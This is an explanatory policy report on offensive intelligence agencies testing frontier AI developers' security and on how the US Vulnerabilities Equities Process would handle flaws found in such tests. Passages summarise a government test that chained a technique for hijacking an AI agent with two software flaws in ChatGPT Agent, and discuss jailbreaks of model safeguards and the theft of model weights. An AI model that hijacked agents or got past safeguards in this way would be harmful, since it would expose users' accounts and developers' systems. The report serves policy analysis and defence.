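# When intelligence agencies that exploit software flaws test AI developers' security

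## Background: agencies that both attack and protect software

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers intelligence for the United States by intercepting foreign communications and breaking into foreign computers. It also protects the US government's most sensitive networks. GCHQ does both jobs for the United Kingdom. Both are offensive agencies, meaning government bodies that break into foreign computer systems for intelligence or military purposes, and part of their work depends on unfixed flaws in commercial software. Some researchers and officials now want government specialists to help test the defences against foreign state attacks at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. An offensive agency has the skills to do this, but it also has its own uses for what it might find.

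### Two missions in one agency

The NSA's intelligence work is called signals intelligence. According to the NSA's recruitment site, this work covers only international terrorists and foreign powers, organisations or persons, and the agency produces intelligence in response to formal requirements from the rest of the government. By that description, an American AI company is not a proper target for intelligence gathering, although some of its foreign customers might be.

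The agency's second mission is cybersecurity, which means stopping threats to "national security systems", broadly the networks that carry classified information or that military and intelligence work depends on. It gives special attention to the Defense Industrial Base, the companies that supply the armed forces. Some of this work is public. In *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, CBS News described an advisory in which the NSA urged operators of these systems to adopt encryption that should withstand future quantum computers, and to isolate whatever they could not upgrade at once.

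In its own descriptions, the NSA does not strictly separate its two missions. It also says it "enables computer network operations", a phrase that normally covers both attack and defence. A recruitment page, *Mission Is Just The Beginning*, lists combined defensive and offensive operations among the services of the cybersecurity side. Recruitment copy is weak evidence, though, about what one part of the agency may tell another.

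### One flaw, two uses

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a product that lets someone make it do what its maker did not intend, such as hand over another user's files. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. A person can find a flaw without managing to build a useful exploit for it. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor, the maker of the product, does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. Intruders prize zero-days because no update exists for them, so even a target that installs every update promptly is not protected.

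The NSA faces a difficulty because the people it spies on and the people it protects buy the same products. Suppose a foreign defence ministry and an American power company run the same email server, and the NSA finds a zero-day in it. The agency can keep quiet and read the ministry's mail, which leaves the power company open to anyone else who finds the flaw, or it can tell the vendor, whose update closes the hole for both. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the two options "mutually exclusive" in *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*, a 2015 essay on his site Schneier on Security.

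That is nearly right, with two exceptions. An agency can quietly protect government networks against a flaw that it keeps; Schneier wondered whether the NSA does this, and thought it dangerous for everybody else. A flaw can also remain useful to attackers after an update fixes it, because many organisations install updates late. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists attacks on software that users have not updated among the ways to break into an AI company. But an agency cannot restrict a vendor's general update to friendly users.

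The US government uses an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or retain it. Disclosing a flaw means telling the vendor so that the vendor can fix it, and retaining it means keeping it secret for use. Officials call an agency's stake in this decision an equity. One agency may have an equity in getting the flaw fixed and another in using it, and the NSA, with its two missions, can have both.

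### Why a developer might want a state-level tester

The model weights are probably the most valuable things on a frontier developer's servers. They are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they hold its abilities. Training is expensive, with RAND citing a reported cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but copying the weights is not. A thief who has them needs only the computing power to run them and the model's basic design, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights. The thief also avoids any monitoring and restrictions that the developer imposes on ordinary customers.

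To learn how such a theft might happen, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover of the site. They rated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, the most capable being well-funded state operations. They judged that eight of the 38 were likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but likely feasible for at least one of the top two. A company that prepares only for criminals would have little reason to defend against those eight.

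Many of the national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is the basis of the argument for bringing in an offensive agency. A private testing firm can imitate attacks it has read about and may employ former intelligence staff, but it has no access to the methods intelligence services use now. The NSA has its own methods and studies those of its rivals.

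It is harder to say how much this advantage matters. RAND's ratings are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones. One of their biggest disagreements was over whether an attacker can draw on a ready stock of zero-days. RAND also wrote before the AI models of 2026. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws, and other developers have since introduced models with similar abilities, as Defense One reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A private team with such a model can presumably find some zero-days that would have required a state's resources in 2024. The model helps less with imitating a state that plants an employee in the company or tampers with its hardware before delivery.

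Some have still called for government help. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues for it on the grounds that AI companies lack the tools, authorities and resources to counter states alone. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) included independent government penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in the strictest of the regulatory schemes they sketched. They also suggested giving developers wider access to government testers under a voluntary arrangement. A new institute within the Department of Commerce would be in charge of the strictest scheme, so government testing need not mean testing by an intelligence agency, though a civilian institute might not be able to hire or borrow the same skills.

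### Testing the defences and testing the model

A security test is an authorised attempt to break into a developer's systems as a real attacker would. The testers try to reach something they shouldn't be able to, such as the model's weights, and in the process they learn how the network fits together, what software it runs and which employees hold the important passwords. A model evaluation measures what an AI model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in other people's software. Evaluators give the model questions and tasks, and may never access the developer's internal network. People call both activities "red-teaming", which makes official texts on the subject hard to read.

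Governments routinely evaluate AI models, and do so fairly openly. The main American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Department of Commerce. It has a new name built around "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, and the NSA's British counterparts say they have access to Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

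Under an executive order of June 2026, the NSA now runs a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Breaking Defense (2026) described it as a test of AI models, not of their developers' networks. In August, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted access to "all the models". Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through the developer's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. None of these requires breaking into a developer's systems.

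Much less is public about security tests. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the closest well-documented case. A CAISI team examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown flaws. The team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The resulting exploit worked about half the time. It let an attacker control the computer systems open to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. However, the team tested a product, not OpenAI's internal network, and CAISI has no foreign intelligence mission that would give it a reason to keep the flaws secret.

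In a second case, the roles were reversed, and a developer's model was used to test government systems. An Associated Press report, which NDTV carried as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, cited an unnamed US official who said that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on the tests. The official said Mythos identified flaws within hours, but cautioned that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had earlier told a Senate hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Warner's account implies that Mythos exploited flaws, while the official's does not. The NSA declined to comment.

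The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive issued on 5 June, comes closer than any other official text to describing an NSA security test of a developer. It gave the NSA, through its AI Security Center, and several other parts of government 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced American AI technology. These partnerships may include "joint AI red-team exercises", shared threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. The directive does not specify whether the exercises would attack models or networks. It also offers technical support "similar to" what the Defense Industrial Base receives, which suggests that AI developers are not automatically part of that base.

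News searches turned up no confirmed case of an offensive agency testing a frontier developer's own network. This is only weak evidence that no such test has happened, because the agency would have good reason to classify it and few companies publicize how outsiders got into their networks.

### An example: a flaw in the virtualisation software

There is no public case to examine, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a team from the NSA, with a frontier AI developer's written permission, tries to steal the developer's model weights. The developer relies on virtualisation software, which divides one physical server into several simulated computers, or virtual machines, and prevents a program in one from reaching the others. The team finds a flaw that lets a program break out of its virtual machine and take over the whole server, and uses it to reach the weights. A different company makes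 the virtualisation software and does not know about the flaw. The NSA also collects intelligence on foreign governments that run the same software in their own data centres.

The team could tell only the developer, which could then move the weights to separate servers or switch off the faulty feature. But the developer could not repair another company's product, and it would presumably have to keep the flaw secret from its own supplier. If the team told only the vendor, every customer, including the foreign governments, would eventually receive an update. Meanwhile, the developer would keep relying on a barrier that the testers had already broken. Telling both would protect the developer soonest, but the NSA would lose its access to the foreign data centres as they installed the update. If the team told neither, the agency would keep its access, and the developer would receive a report that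 left out how the testers had reached the weights.

This arrangement creates two conflicts of interest. First, the developer invited the agency in to find flaws, but the agency may benefit from leaving a particular flaw unrepaired. Second, the team needs to see the developer's network from the inside, possibly including records of what foreign customers ask the model, and it works for an agency whose other mission is to collect foreign intelligence. This second conflict would remain even if the team reported every flaw to everyone concerned.

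## How governments decide whether to disclose a flaw

Under the formal rules, the NSA could not decide by itself what to do about the virtualisation flaw. It would normally have to submit the flaw to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The VEP's current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless an agency can demonstrate an overriding interest in using a flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter binds civilian and military staff as well as contractors, and it covers open-source software and industrial control systems as well as commercial products.

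The charter also excludes some flaws and has a classified annex of exceptions, so a flaw found while testing an AI developer's security might never enter the process. The steps below assume that it does enter.

### From discovery to decision

To enter the VEP, a flaw must be "newly discovered" and not "publicly known". A flaw is newly discovered if the government learned of it after 16 February 2010, when the original policy took effect, although agencies may also submit older flaws. It is not publicly known if the vendor is unaware of it and nobody has published information about it.

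The agency that finds the flaw sends the VEP's secretariat a description of it, the names of the affected products, and a recommendation to disclose or retain it. The agency must do this "as soon as is practicable". That is not a fixed deadline, so the agency has some time to study the flaw, and perhaps to build an exploit for it, before anyone else in government hears about it.

After acknowledging the submission, the secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. An agency that claims an equity in the flaw then has five business days to agree with the recommendation or object to it. If one objects, technical experts from the agency that found the flaw hold talks with the objector and the secretariat within seven business days. If the participants cannot agree, they draw up options for the Equities Review Board (ERB), the group of agencies that makes the decision.

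The ERB meets monthly, or sooner if something is urgent. When the agencies with an equity agree, the board ratifies their recommendation. When they disagree, the board's members try to reach a consensus and vote on a preliminary decision if they can't. If an agency with an equity disagrees with the result, it has five business days to contest it. The dispute then goes to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body through which the president settles security disagreements between departments. The charter sets no time limit for this appeal, and the government cannot disclose the flaw until it is over.

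If the government decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it normally informs the vendor, within seven business days where possible. The agency should then follow up so that the board can judge whether the vendor's response is good enough. If the vendor ignores the flaw or moves too slowly, the government may take other steps to limit the danger.

If the government decides to retain a flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until the government discloses it, it becomes public, or something else removes the risk. An agency that discovers attackers exploiting a retained flaw must report this immediately, and the agencies must resume discussing the flaw by the next business day.

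The vendor could wait roughly two months to hear about the virtualisation flaw, even if nobody appealed. This would happen if the agencies disagreed, every stage took its full time and the flaw just missed a monthly meeting. Meanwhile, the AI developer would be relying on faulty software. The charter lets agencies warn organisations that are "actively threatened" by an attack without waiting for the board, but a developer whose only intruders were invited testers might not qualify.

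### Who sits on the board

Ten departments and agencies have seats on the ERB:

- the Office of Management and Budget;
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies;
- the Department of the Treasury;
- the Department of State;
- the Department of Justice, including the FBI;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its civilian cyber-defence centre and the Secret Service;
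- the Department of Energy;
- the Department of Defense, including the NSA, US Cyber Command (the armed forces' hacking arm) and a cybercrime centre;
- the Department of Commerce;
- the Central Intelligence Agency.

Other agencies can join the discussion of a particular flaw if they can show they have a stake in it. Both the intelligence and defensive sides of the NSA take part.

Most of these departments do not break into foreign computers as part of their work. Treasury and Energy are concerned with banks and power grids, and Commerce with American vendors. If each member had one vote, the offensive agencies could not easily win alone. However, the charter does not specify how large a majority must be, or whether the Department of Defense votes once or its components vote separately. The public also does not know how the votes go. In *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities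 in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an early 2025 article in the computer security newsletter Zero Day, an aide to Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, complained that nobody outside could tell how often the agencies were unanimous, how often the offensive ones outvoted the defensive ones, or how many decisions followed an appeal.

Vendors, AI developers and appointed representatives of the public have no seat on the body that decides whether to disclose a flaw. Civil liberties groups objected to this when they saw the 2010 policy, but the 2017 charter still limited membership to government. The Commerce Department probably comes closest to representing AI developers, because it houses CAISI, the civilian evaluator of AI models, but the charter does not name CAISI itself.

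The NSA runs the secretariat of the U.S. government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). It receives submissions, notifies the other agencies, joins talks between agencies that disagree, keeps the records and writes the annual report. The VEP charter requires it to do this neutrally and independently while remaining under the authority of the Secretary of Defense. The VEP Director, the White House official who oversees the process, can give the job to another agency if that agency's head agrees, and some critics want it moved.

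The secretariat has no vote of its own, and much of its work is clerical. But the NSA, which runs it, is also the agency most likely to want a flaw for intelligence, and it holds the records that would show how often its view prevails. If the NSA found a flaw in one of its own security tests, it would also submit the flaw for review, take part in the decision and keep the records. If the decision was to disclose, it would normally notify the vendor too.

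The NSA also handles flaws in cryptographic functions that it has certified or approved, which could matter in such a test. An agency that finds one must report it to the NSA, which takes responsibility for the flaw and submits it to the process.

### What the board weighs

An annex to the charter gives the considerations that should inform every decision, in four groups. The board may consider other things too.

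| Type of equity | What the board considers |
|---|---|
| Defensive | How widely people use the product and how much they rely on its security; how severe the flaw is and what access an attacker needs; how likely attackers are to find it; whether settings or other protections limit the harm; whether the vendor will fix it and users will install the fix; whether defenders could detect an attack |
| Intelligence, law enforcement and operational | What the flaw has produced or could produce; whether it works against priority targets; whether the agencies have another way to get the same result; whether disclosure would reveal sources or methods |
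| Commercial | How the government's relations with industry would suffer if its knowledge of the flaw came out |
| International | How the government's foreign relations would suffer if its knowledge of the flaw came out |

The list supports arguments both for and against disclosing the virtualisation flaw. Many companies rely on the product to keep programs apart, so the defensive case for disclosure is strong. An official who wanted to retain the flaw could answer that an attacker must first get a program running inside one of the virtual machines. The official could also cite the intelligence from the foreign data centres, although this argument would be weaker if the NSA had another way into them.

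One defensive consideration can favour secrecy. When a vendor releases an update, attackers can compare the new code with the old, find the flaw that was fixed, and use it against anyone who has not yet installed the update. The board therefore considers whether enough users will install the update to outweigh the help it gives attackers. This argument for secrecy has some force for industrial equipment that runs for years without updates, but less for a frontier developer with a competent security team. Even then, the board would also have to consider the product's other users.

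The commercial group of considerations covers only the damage to relations between government and industry if the government's knowledge of a flaw came out. Harm to users falls under the defensive group. An AI developer that learned the NSA had kept secret a flaw found in its test might well refuse another test and might warn other companies, a risk that would naturally fall under the commercial group. But this damage would occur only if the developer found out, so the consideration could favour better secrecy as easily as disclosure.

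The annex assigns no weights to these considerations. The charter calls for repeatable methods "to the extent possible and practical", but those methods remain unknown. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and once worked on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. She said even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from many flaws, because other companies build its code into products such as medical devices and banking machines, and Microsoft cannot see all of them. A government board presumably knows even less about where a vendor's code is used.

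### Choices between disclosing and retaining

The board does not have to choose between telling the vendor everything and telling nobody anything. The charter gives four other options:

- telling certain organisations how to reduce the danger without revealing the flaw;
- limiting how the government itself may use the flaw;
- informing US and allied government bodies at a classified level;
- informing the vendor by indirect means, which the charter does not explain.

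Whatever the board decides, the agency that submitted the flaw must also discuss protective measures with the other members, and these discussions may include people outside government.

The first of these could be valuable to an AI developer. The NSA might advise the company to move its model weights to separate servers without explaining why. The developer would be safer, and the agency would keep its access to the foreign data centres. But everyone else who used the software would remain exposed, and a capable security team might guess the reason from the advice. The developer would also have to trust that the advice was complete, because it could not check a repair for a problem it had not seen.

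An option like this makes retaining the flaw more attractive to the agency because it addresses the tested company's most obvious complaint. Whether it also makes retaining the flaw easier to justify depends mainly on how many other people rely on the product and how likely an enemy is to find the same flaw.

### How the policy became public

The VEP grew out of directives on cybersecurity and a plan for coordinating offensive capabilities. It took effect in February 2010, but officials kept its existence classified. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA reviewed the flaws it held internally but did not bring them to the NSC, and that there was no robust process for involving other agencies. The agency with the largest interest in using flaws was, in effect, deciding by itself whether to disclose them, although the written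 policy required otherwise.

The secrecy ended because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. When researchers revealed the flaw in April 2014, Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied the report and said that the government would have disclosed such a serious flaw. It also revealed that a formal process existed, which it described as "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". Later that month Daniel published a White House statement with some of the questions he asked when an agency wanted to keep a flaw secret, including how likely someone else was to find it. The annex to the 2017 charter covers many of the same questions in more detail.

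The government released the text of the 2010 policy in 2016, after a lawsuit. Zero Day notes that it emphasised the government's interests, while the 2017 revision gave priority to the public's interest and put the National Security Council in charge.

Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, explained the revision in a statement that Sauter (2017) reproduced in *Document*, on the website Lawfare. He referred to recent incidents "of global impact", which would include the attacks that used EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the NSA. Joyce defended keeping some flaws secret, arguing that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament" because criminals and rival states would keep finding and using their own. He also said that exploits help the government identify attackers and gather evidence against them. But he thought withholding every flaw would be irresponsible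 too. He predicted that journalists would write about "massive stockpiles" that did not exist.

Joyce said annual reports would prove him right on this last point, and he promised to release figures to the public. The charter, however, required an annual report with an unclassified summary only for the participating agencies and NSC staff. It allowed but did not require the government to share the report with Congress.

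### What the official figures show

In December 2019, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to send the intelligence committees a classified report every year (50 U.S.C. § 3316a). The report must give the number of flaws that agencies submitted to the VEP, the number they disclosed, and the number they excluded from review, by category. An unclassified appendix must give only the number of flaws disclosed and the number of those known to have been fixed. A 2022 amendment requires the director to publish the appendix.

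The only count found in searches is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Wyden published in January 2025. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP in fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023). Of these, 29 were first submissions. The other ten came from earlier years, so the board had previously decided to keep them secret and later reversed its decision.

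The government has claimed that it discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws that go through the process. The count of 39 disclosed flaws is not enough to check this, because calculating the rate also requires the number retained. If agencies submitted 32 new flaws that year and disclosed 29, they kept three and the rate for new flaws was just over 90 percent. If they submitted 58 and disclosed 29, the rate was 50 percent. The published page is consistent with both cases. The committees should have the number retained in their classified report, but they cannot publish it freely.

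Ten of the 39 disclosures were older flaws, so dividing 39 by the number of new submissions would overstate the disclosure rate. These ten also show that a flaw can count as retained in one year and disclosed in another. Officials who eventually disclose nearly every flaw, but only after years of use, can truthfully report a high rate while leaving users exposed for much of that time. The appendix does not reveal how long the government had held the ten flaws or why it disclosed them. It may have learned that somebody else was exploiting them, or they may have stopped being useful.

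Even a proper disclosure rate would count all flaws equally. An agency could disclose nine minor flaws in obscure products, keep one that gave access to most of the world's data centres, and still have a rate of 90 percent. The relevant rate for a developer deciding whether to let the NSA test its defences would be the one for serious flaws in the software that protects model weights, and nobody publishes it.

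The second total that the law requires, the number of disclosed flaws that have since been fixed, is missing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote that this number is unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect the information. That is hard to reconcile with the charter, which says the disclosing agency should follow up with the vendor and the secretariat should keep records. The agencies may follow up case by case and never compile the results, or they may often not follow up. Either way, the government cannot show that its disclosures made anyone safer, although many vendors surely did issue fixes.

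According to Zero Day, appendices were due for years going back to 2018, but by early 2025 only the one for fiscal 2023 had appeared. Searches for the fiscal 2024 and 2025 appendices found neither. Some of these gaps may be lawful. The U.S. Code lets the director skip the report if Congress has already received the same information in the VEP's own annual report, and the duty to publish applies only to appendices that accompany the director's report. An outsider cannot tell whether the director used this exception or missed the deadline.

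### Who runs the process now

Only the reporting duty is law, so a president can rewrite the rest of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process without going to Congress. An intelligence agency that significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit must inform the intelligence committees within 30 days. It is unclear whether that duty covers changes to how the Equities Review Board votes or what it weighs. Searches found no public revision of the charter in 2025 or 2026, but there could be a classified one, or practice could have changed under the same text.

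Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, thought the practice was quite likely to change. He told Zero Day that the Trump administration, which had promised more offensive hacking, could decide that the government was disclosing too much and start keeping flaws secret by default. The charter's language would not prevent this, since the administration could find an "overriding interest" more often.

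By 2026, AI was a second source of pressure on the VEP, the US process for deciding whether to retain flaws. Healey and Daniel (2026) argued in *After the Flood* that the process must change because AI is about to uncover far more flaws. Staff from up to ten departments examine flaws one by one before a monthly board meeting. If AI models let the NSA find hundreds of flaws where it used to find dozens, the board would either fall behind or approve recommendations without much scrutiny, and most of those recommendations would come from the agencies that found the flaws.

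It is also unclear who oversees the process. The charter makes the White House cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor" the VEP Director, but the White House abolished that post in 2018. The closest match today is the NSC's Special Assistant to the President and Senior Director for Cyber, a job that went to Alexei Bulazel, according to HSToday's *Alexei Bulazel Rejoins National Security Council in Senior Cyber Role*. No public source found for this report links him by name to the VEP or confirms that he still has the job.

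The National Cyber Director has a separate White House office, but nothing public assigns the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to that office either. Matishak (2026), in *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*, reported in November that President Trump intended to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as director. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was to fill the post until the Senate confirmed her. A developer that wanted to complain about how a flaw from its own test was handled would have trouble finding out whom to contact.

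### Britain and Australia

Joyce claimed in 2017 that no other country had a process as advanced or as transparent as the American one. GCHQ published an outline of its own process in November 2018, and the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, published a set of principles in 2019. Like the VEP, both start from a presumption in favour of disclosure and allow exceptions for intelligence needs. They differ from the VEP mainly in who decides. Britain has no equivalent of the ten-member American board, and decisions rest largely with GCHQ, where the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, its defensive arm, has the leading role. In Australia the directorate decides. An outside watchdog checks each agency's conduct, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner in Britain and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security in Australia. A British or Australian developer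 that invited its national agency to test its defences would therefore depend more on that agency's judgment than an American developer would, though a named independent official would monitor the process.

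## Which findings from a test the disclosure process would cover

The VEP's preference for disclosure helps an AI developer only if a finding enters the process, and many findings from a security test might not. A test team could reach the model weights through an unknown flaw in bought software, a bug in the developer's own code, a badly configured server or an employee's password. Officials wrote the U.S. Government charter mainly to cover the first of these, and its public text doesn't mention tests of private companies.

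Searches found no official statement on how the charter would apply to such a test, so the answers below are an interpretation of the charter's wording.

| Finding | Does it enter the VEP? | Who is the vendor? | Must anyone tell the developer? | Would an intelligence agency want to keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw in a commercial product the developer uses | Yes, unless an exception applies | The product's maker | No | Very much, if foreign targets use the product |
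| Flaw in the developer's own internal code | Probably | The developer | Only if the government decides to disclose | Not much, unless others run the same code or the agency wants access to the developer |
| Misconfiguration or stolen password | No | Usually nobody | No | Not much, unless the same weakness exists elsewhere |
| Way around a model's safeguards | Unclear | The model's developer, and sometimes its competitors | Only if it enters the VEP and the government decides to disclose | Sometimes, especially if it hijacks other people's AI agents |
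| Flaw the agency retained before the test | Not as a new finding | The product's maker | No | Very much |

### Bought software and the developer's own code

Two definitions in the charter's Annex A largely determine which findings the process covers. The annex defines a "vulnerability" as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Its examples include security procedures and internal controls, so the term is broad. But only a zero-day can enter the process as a new discovery, and the annex's definition of a zero-day excludes flaws that nobody can exploit.

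The annex does not define "vendor". The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the charter describes the process as deciding whether to notify a company about a flaw "in its product or service", which suggests that the vendor is whoever made the faulty product or service.

The virtualisation flaw from the earlier example easily qualifies. The NSA has just found it, the product's vendor does not know about it, and anyone can buy the product. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, the NSA must tell the vendor. The charter does not require it to tell the AI developer, even though the developer invited the testers in and its weights are at risk. The board may, but need not, send certain organisations protective advice. The developer could therefore learn about the flaw from the vendor's update, along with every other customer. If the board instead retains the flaw, the developer might never learn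 about it.

Military rules on testing do not obviously fill this gap. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8585.01* governs the department's red teams, including how they report findings, but its stated purpose concerns the department's digital infrastructure. *DoDI 8531.01* (2020) sets procedures for the department's part in the VEP, and its other rules deal with flaws in the department's own network.

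Suppose instead that the team finds a bug in a program that the developer's engineers wrote to control who can copy the weights. The bug meets the definition of a vulnerability, but it is less clear whether the charter covers the program. The program is not a commercial product under Annex A, which reserves that term for things available to the general public. It could be part of an "other commercial information system", which the charter also covers, and the list of covered systems begins with "includes", which usually means the list is not exhaustive. On the likelier reading, the bug qualifies and the developer is its own vendor.

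On that reading, whether a bug goes through the process depends on whether the testers have already told the developer. The charter counts a flaw as publicly known once the vendor knows about it, so if the testers describe the bug to the developer's engineers on the day they find it, it no longer meets the threshold and the agency has nothing to submit. Otherwise, the bug remains a zero-day, and officials from up to ten departments may discuss it before the developer hears of it.

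The NSA would have little use abroad for a bug in a program that no foreign target runs, so it would normally lose nothing by reporting the bug at once. It would have more reason to hesitate if the developer had published the code and others had adopted it, or if the agency wanted a way back into the developer's network.

### Settings and passwords

The charter excludes any misconfiguration that sacrifices security for availability, ease of use or resilience, such as an engineer opening a weights server to the whole office so that colleagues can work faster. A misconfiguration that makes nobody's work easier fits the wording less well, but it would be strange for the board to review it, since no vendor could issue an update to fix it. The charter does not list stolen passwords among its exclusions, but it would be strange to review those too, because a password is not a defect in a product.

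This could put much of a test report outside the VEP. The board would have nothing to review if testers got in by guessing passwords or bribing staff, both of which are on RAND's list of ways to get at model weights.

The exclusion makes sense for a process about notifying vendors. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar distinction when describing separate rules for flaws in federal agencies' own systems. It says agencies must deal with problems they control, such as configuration, and should work with vendors on bugs in commercial products. In a test of an AI developer, however, the developer controls the settings but the testers know what is wrong with them, and the charter does not require the testers to tell the developer.

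Most misconfigurations are of little use to an intelligence agency because they exist at only one company. But a vendor may ship a product with an unsafe default setting that thousands of customers never change. The agency could exploit that setting in foreign networks, so it would have as much reason to keep quiet about it as about a zero-day. It could also argue that the charter did not require it to submit the finding. The charter also excludes the discovery that a product has no security features by design, so an agency could withhold that finding on the same grounds.

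### Ways around a model's safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards. Annex A's definition of a vulnerability seems broad enough to include jailbreaks, since a safeguard is a kind of internal control and people can exploit its weaknesses.

But the charter also excludes "misuse of available device features that enables non-standard operation". That fairly describes typing a strange request into an ordinary text box to make a model do something its developer forbids. Someone who thought jailbreaks should enter the VEP could reasonably reply that a model is not a device, and that a jailbreak defeats a security control rather than misusing a feature.

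AI companies don't agree on this either. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. But Anthropic lets anyone report jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its model Fable 5. An NSA lawyer who wanted to keep jailbreaks out of the VEP could cite the first three companies' practice.

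The vendor would be the model's developer, but some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. If the agency told only the company that invited it to test, the other affected companies would remain exposed.

An intelligence agency probably has little need to keep ordinary jailbreaks of American models secret, since developers already give government evaluators versions with reduced safeguards. It would have more use for a way to hijack someone else's AI agent. CAISI's team combined such a technique with two software flaws in its test of ChatGPT Agent. An intelligence agency that hijacked a foreign official's AI agent might be able to read whatever the official had given it access to. The two software flaws would probably qualify for the VEP even if the hijacking technique did not, so the process might cover only part of an attack.

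### Flaws the agency already held

The NSA may come to a test with flaws it found years ago and that the board has allowed it to keep secret. Between yearly reviews, the agencies must discuss such a flaw again only if one of them finds malicious activity that exploits it. An authorised test is not malicious, so the agencies would not have to discuss the flaw before the next review even if the test proved that it gave direct access to a frontier developer's weights.

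Annex A treats "new zero-day vulnerability information" as newly discovered, which might help the developer, because an official could argue that the danger to the weights is new information. The argument is weak, since the agency has learned about one customer and not about the flaw itself. The board can meet early for an urgent matter, but somebody would have to request the meeting.

The test team would have three options:

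- **Leave the flaw out of the test.** The developer might then pass a test that a foreign service with the same flaw would beat, and would not know that the testers had held back.
- **Use the flaw and report it.** The board would have to reverse its decision or agree to let the developer in on the secret. The second may be possible, because the charter allows the government to restrict knowledge of a flaw to itself "and potentially other partners".
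- **Use the flaw and omit it from the report.** The developer would know that the team had reached the weights but not how. Its monitoring systems might also record the attack, and its engineers could then work out the flaw.

An agency that wanted to protect its secret would probably leave the flaw out. A promise to report every flaw found during the test would not prevent this, because the agency found the flaw before the test. Some old flaws may never have come before the board, since agencies do not have to submit those found before February 2010.

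### The exception for rapid disclosure

The charter exempts flaws that come from "security researcher activity and incident response" from board review if the intention is to disclose them rapidly. This could suit an AI developer well, because the NSA's testers could tell the vendor and the developer within days, and no other agency could object through the VEP.

It is unclear whether the exception applies to these findings. The charter does not define "security researcher", and the phrase may refer to outsiders who report flaws to the government. It also does not specify who must intend to disclose the flaw, or what happens if the agency changes its mind after seeing how useful the flaw is. Even if the exception applies, it only removes the board's review and does not require anyone to disclose the flaw.

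Officials have been much clearer about flaws that outsiders report in federal agencies' systems. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, from CISA, the government's civilian cyber-defence agency, covers the policies for such reports. In a statement about the draft, CISA (2019) promised that the reports "don't go to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process" (VEP). It also ruled out what it called "catch and keep", so agencies could ask researchers to stay silent only for a reasonable time. According to HackerOne's summary, *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, agencies must not submit these flaws to the VEP "or any similar process". The directive would not cover flaws that NSA staff find inside a private company, but it shows that the government can rule out retention for a whole class of findings when it wants outsiders to trust it.

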